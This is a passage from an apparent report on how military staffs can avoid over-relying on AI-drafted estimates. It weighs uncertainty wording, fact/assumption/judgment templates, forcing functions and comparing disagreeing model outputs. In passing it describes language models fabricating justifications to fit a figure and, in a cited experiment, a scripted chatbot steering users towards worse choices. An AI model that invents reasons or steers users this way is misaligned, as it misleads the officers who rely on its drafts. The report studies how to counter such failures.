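*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) takes the opposite position, that models should express uncertainty more as people do, and do so consistently. The disagreement is over whether a model can use human expressions of doubt without gaining the credibility that readers give to a person. The experiments on greetings and pronouns suggest that any such gain is small, at least in text. That favours keeping "I'm not sure" if the only alternative is to leave the doubt unstated.

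### Attributing the doubt to a named system

Another option is to keep the doubt but attribute it to the software. Suppose that a model cannot find a crossing time for 2nd Battalion in the division order and uses 1st Battalion's time instead:

| Style | Wording |
|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but I think 2nd Battalion crosses at 0400." |
| No hedge | "2nd Battalion crosses at 0400." |
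| Impersonal hedge | "It is unclear when 2nd Battalion crosses, but 0400 is likely." |
| Named system | "The document search found no crossing time for 2nd Battalion. This draft uses 1st Battalion's time, 0400." |

The impersonal hedge could mean that the order itself is unclear or that the model missed the relevant line. A similar ambiguity arose in the rewriting study. One participant changed a chatbot's "I can't" to "An AI chatbot cannot", which describes a limit of the software, and another changed it to "It is impossible to", which describes a fact about the world. First-person hedges may work better partly because they make clear that the doubt is about the answer, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

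Naming the system also makes this clear without using "I". Cohn and colleagues ran the closest test, comparing "I found" with "the system found", but the answers in it expressed no doubt. The last version in the table also gives more information than the others, so a fair test would compare it with "I found no crossing time for 2nd Battalion" and keep everything else the same.

The name should describe a function, because a personal name would bring back one of the cues the style is meant to remove. Some earlier proposals recommend mechanical verbs such as "search" and "retrieve" over "know" and "think". The statement must also be true. A language model can write "the document search found no crossing time" without searching anything, so the software should produce that sentence from a record of the search.

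This wording helps when text moves from the chat into an order. Orders don't include phrases like "I'm not sure, but I think", so an officer would have to delete the phrase, and the warning could disappear with it. A note about the missing time can stay beside the draft until someone finds the correct time.

### What a terse style costs

A terse answer may leave out reasons that an impersonal one could still give. In the experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Cutting the explanations would have removed these clues that the answers were wrong, but also nine explanations with no obvious contradiction. Some participants in the rewriting study cut elaborations and qualifiers because "overexplaining" seemed human. An instruction to "be terse and mechanical" could have the same effect, so it would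 be safer to tell the model to omit greetings and praise but keep reasons, conditions and sources.

Some officers may stop using an aid they find unpleasant. Many participants in that study found human-like text easier and more natural to work with. However, many also worried it could mislead people, and some called it "creepy". None of these experiments measured how many people would abandon a terse aid. GenAI.mil offers more than one commercial model, so an officer who dislikes the headquarters' plain version could switch to a friendlier one without its warnings.

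A friendly style can also lose users. The 2025 review *Humanizing Machines* warns that human-like cues raise expectations, so a single failure can cause more anger and lower satisfaction. But Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people were more forgiving of errors by a human-like chatbot.

A headquarters could let officers ask questions conversationally but deliver the answers as a plain document. An experiment by Anderl and colleagues, also cited in *The Decision to Verify*, offers some support for this. People found information more credible in a conversation than in static text, and they were worse at detecting inaccuracies when it was presented conversationally. Officers could still talk through a problem, but the text they have to check would look less like a colleague's reply.

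## Templates that separate facts, assumptions and judgments

A plain document can still combine a measurement, a guess and a conclusion in one sentence. An officer who reads "the bridge carries 70 tonnes, so our tanks will be in position before the enemy reserve arrives" and recognises the load limit may accept the rest too. A template puts each claim on its own line and labels it as a fact, an assumption or a judgment. The officer can then look up the source of a fact, ask what happens if an assumption fails, and see what a judgment is based on.

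### The rule for analysts and planners

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the source of the fixed likelihood terms, also requires analysts to keep facts, assumptions and judgments apart. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. A Belfer Center report (2024) traces its standards to a US law, passed after the 9/11 attacks, that called for intelligence products that follow "proper analytic tradecraft".

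Analysts should state an assumption when their argument would fail without it or when it fills an important gap in the information, but they don't have to list every assumption. They should explain how their judgments would change if a stated assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are developments that would alter a judgment if detected. Under a separate standard, they should describe the quality and credibility of their sources.

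Planners use the terms "fact" and "assumption" for a slightly different purpose. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, Hammons's primer for joint planners, quotes the definitions in the 2017 edition of US joint planning doctrine. A fact is "a statement of information known to be true". An assumption is a supposition about the present or future that planners presume to be true because they lack facts. NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, accepts an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. A staff may not assume away a critical problem such as an enemy capability. If an assumption proves false, the staff needs an alternative for the changed situation, called a branch plan.

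NATO staffs also fill in a table with columns for factors, deductions and conclusions. In the doctrine's example, the factor is that the existing seaports can handle only a limited volume of traffic. The deduction is that they cannot support a rapid deployment of heavy forces, and one conclusion is to send troops ahead to expand the ports. The deduction is a judgment in the directive's sense, while the conclusion is an action the staff should plan.

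People find this sorting difficult too. Hammons opens with an imagined planning group that cannot agree on which facts matter or which assumptions it needs, and so misses its briefing. He writes that real groups lose hours in the same way. A model could save some of that time by drafting the table, provided the staff did not treat the draft as settled.

### A test for each category

The template needs tests that an officer can apply quickly:

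- A fact has a source that someone can check.
- An assumption lacks such a source, but the staff takes it as true so that planning can go on.
- A judgment is something the writer inferred from facts and assumptions.

Some claims fail all three tests. A control measure that a model invented has no source, planning doesn't depend on it, and nothing else in the draft implies it. The template should mark such a claim as unsupported instead of forcing it into the nearest category.

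The test for a fact is weaker than the definition in doctrine, because a claim passes if someone reported it, and the source can be wrong. The column would be more accurate if it were labelled "reported" and each entry gave the reporter and date, as in "engineers measured a 70-tonne limit on 3 June".

Verb tense does not reliably distinguish facts from assumptions. Hammons advises planners to write facts in the present tense and assumptions in the future tense, which may help people draft them. But a model that sorted statements by tense would label "the bridge is undamaged" a fact even if nobody had looked at the bridge since the last attack, which would make the statement an assumption.

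### A bridge and an enemy reserve

Suppose that a model drafts this passage for a staff estimate:

> The bridge can carry 70 tonnes, so our 65-tonne tanks can cross tonight and be in position by 0600. The enemy reserve is 60 kilometres away and will arrive at about 0900. The tanks will therefore be in place first.

The first step is to list the claims, including unstated ones the text depends on. The draft gives the reserve's arrival time but not its departure time or speed, so each of those needs its own line. The next step is to cite a source paragraph for each claim, or to write "none". The model's own draft can't serve as the source. According to Federal News Network, the intelligence community now has standards for citing AI-generated reporting, so a reader should at least be able to tell when a cited document is itself machine-written.

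The officer or the software then assigns the categories and links each judgment to the lines it rests on:

| Line | Claim | Category | Source or basis |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers measured the bridge's limit at 70 tonnes on 3 June | Fact | Engineer report, paragraph 3 |
| 2 | Each tank weighs 65 tonnes | Fact | Vehicle data table |
| 3 | The bridge has not been damaged since 3 June | Assumption | None |
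| 4 | The enemy reserve was 60 km away at 1800 | Fact | Intelligence summary, paragraph 5 |
| 5 | The reserve will set off at 0600 | Assumption | None |
| 6 | The reserve will average 20 km/h | Assumption | None |
| 7 | The tanks will be in position by 0600 | Judgment | Lines 1, 2 and 3, and the movement plan |
| 8 | The reserve will arrive at about 0900 | Judgment | Lines 4, 5 and 6 |
| 9 | The tanks will be in place first | Judgment | Lines 7 and 8 |

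All three assumptions were missing from the draft. The last step is to find the ones whose failure would overturn line 9. If the bridge is damaged, the tanks may not cross at all, so line 3 needs a flag. For the other two, the officer can work out the arrival time:

arrival time = departure time + distance ÷ speed

At 20 km/h the journey takes three hours, so a reserve that sets off before 0300 will arrive before the tanks are in position. Line 5 therefore needs a flag as well. Line 6 doesn't seem to need one, because a reserve that leaves at 0600 will arrive after 0600 at any speed.

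However, testing one assumption at a time can miss a combination that changes the result. If the reserve leaves at 0330 and averages 20 km/h, it arrives at 0630 and the tanks are still first. If it averages 30 km/h, it arrives at 0530 and the tanks are no longer first. The flag should cover departure time and speed together, and the matching indicator is any sign that the reserve is preparing to move during the night.

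The table also needs a time stamp. Army staffs keep a running estimate, a continuous assessment of whether the operation is going as the commander intended. An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes a field manual's warning that letting these estimates lapse may lead to flawed plans. A report that the reserve was 60 kilometres away at 1800 is weak evidence of where it is at midnight, even if the table still labels it a "fact".

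### What the labels can hide

In the simplest version of this design, the model that wrote the passage also fills in the table. Suppose that paragraph 3 of the engineer report gives the 70-tonne limit for a different bridge, four kilometres upstream. The model applied the limit to the wrong bridge in the draft, and it may well repeat the mistake when it sorts the claims. The limit then appears under "facts" with a paragraph number beside it. This makes it look more verified than it did in the original prose, and an officer short of time will probably go straight to the assumptions.

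The directive's procedure offers little protection here because it only tests what happens if an assumption is wrong. That is reasonable when an analyst has read the sources and is unlikely to have invented one. In a machine draft, the facts should get the same test. If line 1 is false, line 9 fails, so the load limit should be flagged even though it has a citation.

The links between lines can also be false. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications. A model may have reached "0900" by imitating similar estimates, then supplied a speed and a departure time that produce that figure. The software can recalculate the arrival time from its inputs, but this shows only that the figures are consistent.

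A further problem arises when a model splits a judgment into small steps. In the table above, the departure time stands out because it has no source. A longer version could replace it with four lines:

| Claim | Category | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel trucks reached the reserve at 1700 | Fact | Intelligence summary, paragraph 6 |
| The reserve will finish refuelling by 2000 | Judgment | Previous line |
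| The crews will then rest until morning | Judgment | Previous line |
| The reserve will set off at 0600 | Judgment | Previous line |

Every line now has a basis, so nothing looks missing. The weakest claim is that the crews will rest all night, which has no more support than the departure time had before. If each of the three judgments has an 80% chance of being right, given that the previous one is right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A reader who finds each line plausible may not notice that the whole chain is almost as likely to be wrong as right. One remedy is to require an officer to review the whole chain when a judgment is too many steps from a sourced fact. Another is to make the model list the unstated assumption behind every step, although this lengthens a table that already has nine lines for three sentences.

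### How reliably models sort claims

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines its problem before it develops courses of action. Each model was given planning documents for ten invented crises and asked to write a brief on each crisis. The documents included some unconfirmed reports and some figures that did not match. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model graded the briefs against them.

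The models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer a planning judgment. A template filled from such a brief would therefore tend to be most complete under "facts" and least complete under "judgments". The benchmark includes no briefs written by human staffs, so these figures do not show whether people would do better.

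The requirements also listed specific wrong moves, such as treating an attribution made with moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. A typical brief contained three to five wrong moves of various kinds, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief. The prompt had named twelve parts of mission analysis, including facts and assumptions, but the briefs still contained these errors. Naming the parts may have reduced the errors, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without the names.

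About 60% of the failures to meet a requirement were outright omissions. This matters because the template can sort only the claims entered in it. An officer would notice that something was missing if the assumptions column were empty, but a column with five of the eight important assumptions would look complete.

Attaching sources may be easier for models than making judgments. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes one system that produced cited reports with 96% citation accuracy. At that rate, an estimate with 50 cited facts would have about two bad citations. In another study in the survey, no model wrote threat reports that analysts would accept when asked to attribute a complex attack. A report can cite its sources accurately and still make poor judgments, and the sources themselves can be wrong.

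None of these results measures how often a model puts a claim in the right category. A headquarters could measure this by having officers sort the claims in old estimates and comparing the model's labels with theirs. The most important figure would be the share of the model's "facts" that the officers had put in another category. Officers will disagree on some claims. Four planners who graded a sample of the MA-Bench briefs agreed only moderately on whether a brief met a requirement, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Van Gelder (2019) also questions whether raters can reliably score intelligence products against the directive's standards.

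### Evidence from analysts

No published study appears to have tested this template on machine-drafted military estimates. The nearest evidence on trained analysts comes from trials of structured analytic techniques, written procedures that make analysts set out their reasoning. One of these, the key assumptions check, closely resembles the template's last step, but the best-known trials tested another, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst using it rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

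Studies of the analysis of competing hypotheses have had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues found that the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without experience as analysts. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had just learned the technique with others from the same cohort. The trained analysts were better at assessing which information was useful, but their probability judgments were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019) that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the technique may have made their judgments less consistent. The two later papers share two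 authors, so they are not fully independent.

These trials suggest that a sensible procedure does not necessarily improve judgments, even when professionals use it. The trials may also have tested more favourable conditions than a completed template offers, because an analyst who fills in a matrix has to think about each entry, while an officer who receives a completed template only has to read it. If the benefit comes from deciding where a claim belongs, the officer loses it when a model does the sorting.

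*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that leaves more of that decision to the user. It breaks documents into claims, the evidence for them, the often unstated rules that connect the two, and the conditions under which a claim would fail. The model can propose changes to an argument, but a person must accept each one before it takes effect. The extracted record stays fixed, and users mark its entries as confirmed, questioned or rejected, so a later reader can see what the software got wrong.

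Four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the system. They distinguished the role that evidence plays in an argument from the weight it deserves, which depended on its authority, credibility, age and context. This supports giving source quality a separate column, since the word "fact" describes only the role. The reported findings concern how the experts reasoned with the system, not whether they caught more errors. Requiring an officer to accept each change could also become a formality if there are a hundred to approve.

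Analysts seem to want this kind of structure. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), staff at security operations centres, which monitor computer networks for attacks, said reports should state their assumptions and link evidence to conclusions so that a third party can verify them. But a layout that people like may not change what they accept. PaperTrail's links to evidence did not significantly change reliance. If an officer treats a tidy table as a substitute for the engineer report, the table could discourage checking, as step scores did in the medical experiment.

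The template also takes time to check. If every three sentences produced nine lines, a forty-sentence estimate would produce 120, and an officer spending 20 seconds on each line would need 40 minutes. A staff could instead apply the template only to the few judgments that would change the commander's decision, and have an officer write the assumptions before looking at the model's list. In the example, the officer would open paragraph 3 of the engineer report to confirm that it describes the right bridge, ask whether anyone has seen the bridge since 3 June, and ask the intelligence section what would show that the reserve was about to move.

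## Requiring a judgment before the advice is shown

A cognitive forcing function controls when the advice appears or what the officer has to do first. For example, the interface can require an officer to write down the assumptions behind an estimate before opening the model's list, so that the officer has something to compare the list with. Hedges, scores and templates change what the officer reads, but an officer in a hurry can skim all of them.

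### From hospitals to software

Doctors used forcing functions before software designers did. As Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) explain in *To Trust or to Think*, many diagnostic errors come from bias or from combining evidence badly, not from a lack of knowledge. Teaching doctors about bias helps only if they remember it when they are with a patient. A forcing function works at the moment of decision. It can be a checklist, a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative, or a diagnostic time-out, which is a pause to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis.

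The medical evidence is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching did. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios. It also describes a study by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors. Those students had to apply the strategies themselves, whereas software can prevent users from continuing until they complete a required step.

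Buçinca and colleagues argue that people who use an AI aid rarely examine each recommendation. Examining one takes effort, so people form a general rule, such as "this aid is usually right", and apply it to later recommendations. Adding an explanation may not help, because people can take its presence as a sign that the aid is competent without reading it closely. A forcing function is supposed to make people examine the current case instead of applying the rule.

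### The founding experiment

To test this, the researchers recruited US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed answers from 199 of them. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Otherwise it suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

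The experiment compared six designs:

- **No AI:** participants saw only the picture and the lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestions appeared at once, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each replacement.
- **Uncertainty:** this was the same, but the AI also gave a confidence percentage when it was unsure.
- **On demand:** participants had to click a button to see the suggestions and explanation.
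- **Update:** participants answered alone, then saw the suggestions and could revise their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestions appeared.

The last three are forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the two plain designs or among the three forcing designs, so they report averages for each group.

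| Measure | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With forcing, participants accepted the AI's wrong ingredient significantly less often and found the right one more than three times as often. They still did much worse on these questions than people without AI, so forcing removed only part of the harm from wrong advice.

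Overall accuracy did not improve, probably because the forcing designs also made people reject some correct advice. A quarter of the scored questions came with wrong advice, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, participants removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the plain designs and 67% with the forcing designs. On these rough figures, forcing would increase correct choices only with an aid that is right less than about 79% of the time. Accepting the AI's ingredient every time would have been right in 75% of cases, more often than either group was.

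The paper's abstract says that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the direct comparison gives weaker support for this than the abstract suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong, which could mean that comfortable designs cause errors, or just that trusting people accept more wrong advice.

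Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Among high scorers, forcing cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefits high scorers, but a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. Both groups also became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). High scorers liked the forcing designs less than the plain ones, so the officers who gain most from a required step might also complain about it.

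### Does the order matter?

Answering first and then revising is the easiest of the three forcing designs to turn into a staff procedure, but the nutrition experiment cannot show whether it works better than a 30-second wait. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. People who saw the recommendation first seem to have anchored on it.

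Few experiments directly compare answering before seeing the advice with seeing it immediately, because so many have everyone answer first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor design, in which participants answer before and after seeing advice, a classic framework, and measures such as RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated without a first answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which every group also answered first, warns that showing the advice together with the question can increase overreliance. A staff officer who opens a model's draft before thinking about the problem is in that position, so judge-advisor experiments may understate overreliance in ordinary staff use.

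Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a stricter form of independence, in which a person and an AI each make a judgment without seeing the other's. If they agree, their judgment stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, which covered subjects such as medical diagnosis and misinformation, this procedure was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person. Berger's explanation is that people cannot tell right advice from wrong well enough to benefit from a chance to revise.

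The procedure needs competent people. Suppose that an aid is right on 80% of two-way choices, each officer is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. The officer and the aid disagree on 38% of the choices, and a second officer settles those. About 83% of the final decisions are then right. If each officer is right on only 60% of the choices, about 74% of the final decisions are right, which is worse than the 80% the staff would get by accepting all the aid's advice. Officers who have read the same mistaken intelligence summary as the model will also tend to make the same errors, so their agreement with the aid is weak evidence that it is right.

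### Tests with language models

Language models produce long drafts rather than single suggestions, so researchers have tried adding steps that force people to question the text. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to review GPT-4o's work on five writing tasks, such as reorganising council minutes and summarising a news article. For each task, the model had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

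Participants rated how ready the output was, completed a forcing step, then rated the output again and wrote feedback. For this step, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step in the plan and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group only clicked "Proceed".

The group asked the assumptions question had the lowest overreliance rate, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group, which had the highest. No forcing group differed significantly from the control group, although the abstract says the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. Participants still considered the what-if question more helpful, so asking officers which step they find useful may be a poor way to choose one.

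An analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks gave the opposite result, with the assumptions group having less than half the control group's odds of writing accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). In that analysis, flawed drafts also came out easier to judge than sound ones, although the unadjusted figures show that they were harder. This could be because the adjusted analysis counted accurate answers as inaccurate and vice versa, in which case the assumptions question did help. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent, but they are not, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the assumptions question.

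*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing in conversation. A chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation while following a script that steered them towards poor choices, such as a worse hotel at a higher price. Participants without protection followed 71.7% of these recommendations. A warning that appeared at the moment of steering cut the figure to 53.7%. People who also had to write a reply to the warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm from the reply. *AI Watchdog* suggests that writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but did not test this.

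Other evidence raises doubts about forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce the effect of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

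In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, however, and in the *AI Watchdog* group that replied to warnings, people did the extra thinking after seeing the AI's text. By then the draft or the chatbot may already have framed the problem for them. Another *AI Watchdog* group did a writing exercise before the conversation, as part of a briefing, and followed 59.3% of the recommendations, compared with 60.0% for people who got only the briefing. These results are a reason to expect little from a box that says "explain why you agree", but neither experiment had people record their own answer before seeing the advice.

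### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against what they gain from a right answer. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the whole task, it makes sense to skip the check. Overreliance should therefore fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable, even if the software doesn't force users to do anything.

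The experiments used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line. In the first study, with 340 participants, the drawn path made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze alone took the most effort. In later studies, overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to check, and it also fell when participants earned more for a right answer.

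This account helps explain the findings on partial explanations, which leave out part of the AI's reasoning so that readers have to work it out. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested them as a forcing function. Ghosh and colleagues cite the work among designs that reduced overreliance, but *AI Watchdog* notes that partial explanations reduced it less than full ones did. Both descriptions can be true if a partial explanation is better than none. In that case, the reasoning people could see reduced overreliance, and hiding the rest weakened the effect. This would fit the same account, because a missing step makes an answer harder to check.

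The two accounts overlap. Buçinca and colleagues agree that effort and motivation matter, and Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing functions as one way of changing the cost of thinking. But they lead to different expectations about some designs:

| Change to the interface | If people apply a general rule | If people weigh costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The source sentence appears beside each claim | Little change, because few people look | Less overreliance, because checking takes seconds |
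| The advice appears after a 30-second wait | Less overreliance, because the wait interrupts the habit | Little change, because checking is no easier |
| The user must answer before seeing the advice | Less overreliance on easy and hard tasks | Less overreliance mainly where the first answer makes an error easy to spot |

The maze results support the cost account on the first row, at least for hard tasks. The nutrition experiment gives some support to the general-rule account on the second row, since the wait was among the designs that helped as a group, but it did not show that the wait works by itself. A headquarters could compare the two remedies by planting wrong movement times in drafts. Some officers would see the relevant line of the division order beside each time, some would estimate the time first, and some would do both. If officers who see only the source line catch nearly all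 the errors, first estimating the time is not worth the extra effort.

### Is an interruption enough?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, criticises research on forcing functions in a post on a statistics blog. She argues that if people decide better merely because someone interrupts them, they may not have been thinking about the task before. The result then provides little evidence about harder cases, in which people think carefully but start from a mistaken belief. She also worries that researchers who explain the improvement simply as people stopping to think will overlook the different reasons people were careless.

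The objection partly applies to the nutrition experiment. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who, more than half the time, chose to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. The remaining participants were presumably more attentive, but a pause may still have worked partly by getting paid online workers to look at the picture. A planner who has spent all day on an operation does not need a reminder to look at it, and is more likely to make the kind of error Hullman considers harder, such as interpreting every report based on a wrong idea about the enemy's plan.

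Hullman concedes that an interruption may well have a large effect compared with anything else a designer could try, and she thinks it better to say so than to credit the improvement to a new explanation or uncertainty display. In the comments on the post, she suggests using forcing functions as a baseline to show how much improvement comes from attention alone. A test of hedges or confidence scores could then include a group that gets only a pause. One commenter replies that interrupting oneself is harder than it sounds, since people can drive to work on autopilot and remember nothing of the journey.

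Defenders of judgment-first designs also reply that although recording an answer interrupts the officer, it produces new information. Any disagreement between the officer and the model then reveals that at least one of them is wrong. In Berger's procedure, the person who gives the first judgment never sees the advice, so the procedure's advantage cannot come from making that person think harder about the advice.

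### A recorded judgment for a course of action

Suppose that a staff must choose between two routes for its reserve, a coast road and a mountain pass. A recorded-judgment procedure could work as follows:

1. The officer reads the order and both courses of action. The software holds back the model's recommendation and any summary that would reveal it.
2. The officer records a preferred course of action, in this case the pass.
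3. The officer adds a confidence level, such as 70%.
4. The officer names one fact that would change the choice: "Heavy vehicles cannot use the pass."
5. The software saves the entry with the time, then shows the model's choice with its reasons and sources. The model prefers the coast road because of enemy patrols near the pass.
6. The officer looks up the named fact in the latest engineer report, then opens the source for the patrols.
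7. The officer records a final choice and the reason for keeping or changing the first one.

The fact in step 4 gives the officer something to check that did not come from the model. Without it, the officer would probably look only into the patrols, because the model's output is about them. It also sets in advance what would justify a change of mind. The confidence level helps the commander see whether a disagreement is worth more time. An officer who was 55% sure can reasonably switch on modest evidence, but if an officer who was 95% sure disagrees with the model, that suggests the officer's judgment or the model's output is missing something important.

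None of the experiments above tested all these steps together. The question in step 4 resembles the what-if question that did worst in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, although here it concerns the officer's own choice and comes before the advice.

If steps 2 to 4 take two minutes, using them for each of forty statements in an estimate would take 80 minutes, so a staff would have to reserve them for a few decisions. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only where software predicts, partly from the AI's uncertainty, that they will improve the result. But language models' certainty is often no lower when they are wrong, so a staff would be safer choosing the decisions by how much harm a mistake would do.

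### Where the procedure breaks

Officers can fill in the fields without thinking, and are most likely to do so when time is short. An entry such as "pass, 50%, enemy situation changes" fills every field but commits its writer to nothing. Required fields and minimum lengths would only make such entries longer. An officer could also paste in another chatbot's answer, which would look like an independent judgment without being one. Supervisors can read a sample of entries and check whether each names a fact that someone could look up. If most do not, the step is taking up time and giving the commander false assurance that someone thought about the problem first.

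Recording a first answer can also anchor an officer to that answer instead of to the aid's advice. An officer who has put a choice in writing may look for reasons to keep it, especially if a superior will see any change. A staff can reduce this pressure by keeping first entries private and showing the commander only the final choice, the reason for it and any fact that decided it. The commander then can't see whether the officer first disagreed with the aid, so the staff has to decide whether it mainly wants the first entry to make officers think or to put a second opinion on record.

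The greatest cost arises when the aid is better than the officer. Suppose that over 100 two-way choices the officer's first answer is right 60 times and the aid is right 80 times, with independent errors:

| First answer | Aid's advice | Choices |
|---|---|---:|
| Right | Right | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

The officer and the aid disagree on 44 choices, and the aid is right on 32 of those. An officer who always switches to the advice ends with 80 right decisions. One who keeps the first answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, ends with 70. To do better than accepting all the advice, the officer would have to settle more than 73% of the disagreements correctly. Step 6 is therefore essential, because looking up the facts gives the officer a chance of reaching that figure.

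In the last row of the table, the officer and the aid agree on the wrong choice. The procedure gives no warning in this case, and the officer may become more confident. The officer should therefore look up the named fact even when the aid agrees. If the engineers closed the pass to heavy vehicles an hour ago, both choices could be based on the same outdated report.

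## Showing disagreeing outputs side by side

When an officer agrees with a wrong answer, nothing on the screen prompts them to look for the mistake. Showing a second machine-written answer beside the first might do so. If the two disagree about whether the brigade has enough fuel to reach its objective, at least one is wrong, however fluent both are. But this helps only if the second answer tends to differ where the first is wrong, and if the officer can find out which to believe.

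### Four kinds of second output

A designer can produce the second output in four ways, and a disagreement means something different in each.

| Design | What the officer sees | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | Several answers to the same prompt, for example three that say the fuel will last and one that says it won't | The answer depends partly on chance, and at least one version is wrong |
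| Answers from different models | One answer from each model | At least one model is wrong, or the models interpreted the question differently |
| A case for and a case against | Two arguments about one answer | Nothing by itself, because the software asked for both sides |
| A model assigned to object | A draft, followed by objections to it | Nothing by itself, because the model would also object to a correct draft |

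When the software always requests an argument against the draft, the officer has to judge the argument by its content. The officer can check an objection such as "The estimate leaves out fuel burned while vehicles wait at the river" by looking up the figure, but "Resupply may prove difficult" could be said of any plan. A debate between models lets each side answer the other's points, but it gives the officer more to read.

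Long drafts also need a layout that makes differences easy to find. *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents one for answers from different models. It splits the answers into matching segments, merges the parts that agree and colours the parts that differ. In a test with 18 people, it took less time and mental effort than comparing models in separate browser tabs. For a headquarters, the merged text is the risky part, because an error that the models share would appear there as agreed text.

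### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes/no questions and each get 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 questions. Each model is wrong alone on the other 16, so they disagree on 32 questions, and those disagreements expose 16 of the first model's 20 errors.

If the models share 15 errors instead, they disagree on only 10 questions, which exposes only 5 of the first model's errors. On the other 15, both give the same wrong answer, because a yes/no question has only one, and their agreement falsely supports it.

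For two models with the same error rate p, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models always fail on the same questions. Fifteen shared errors correspond to a correlation of about 0.69. The middle row of this table uses 0.56, a value measured on current models.

| Errors in common | Disagreements | First model's errors exposed | Agreed answers that are wrong |
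|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 (independent) | 32 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 68 (6%) |
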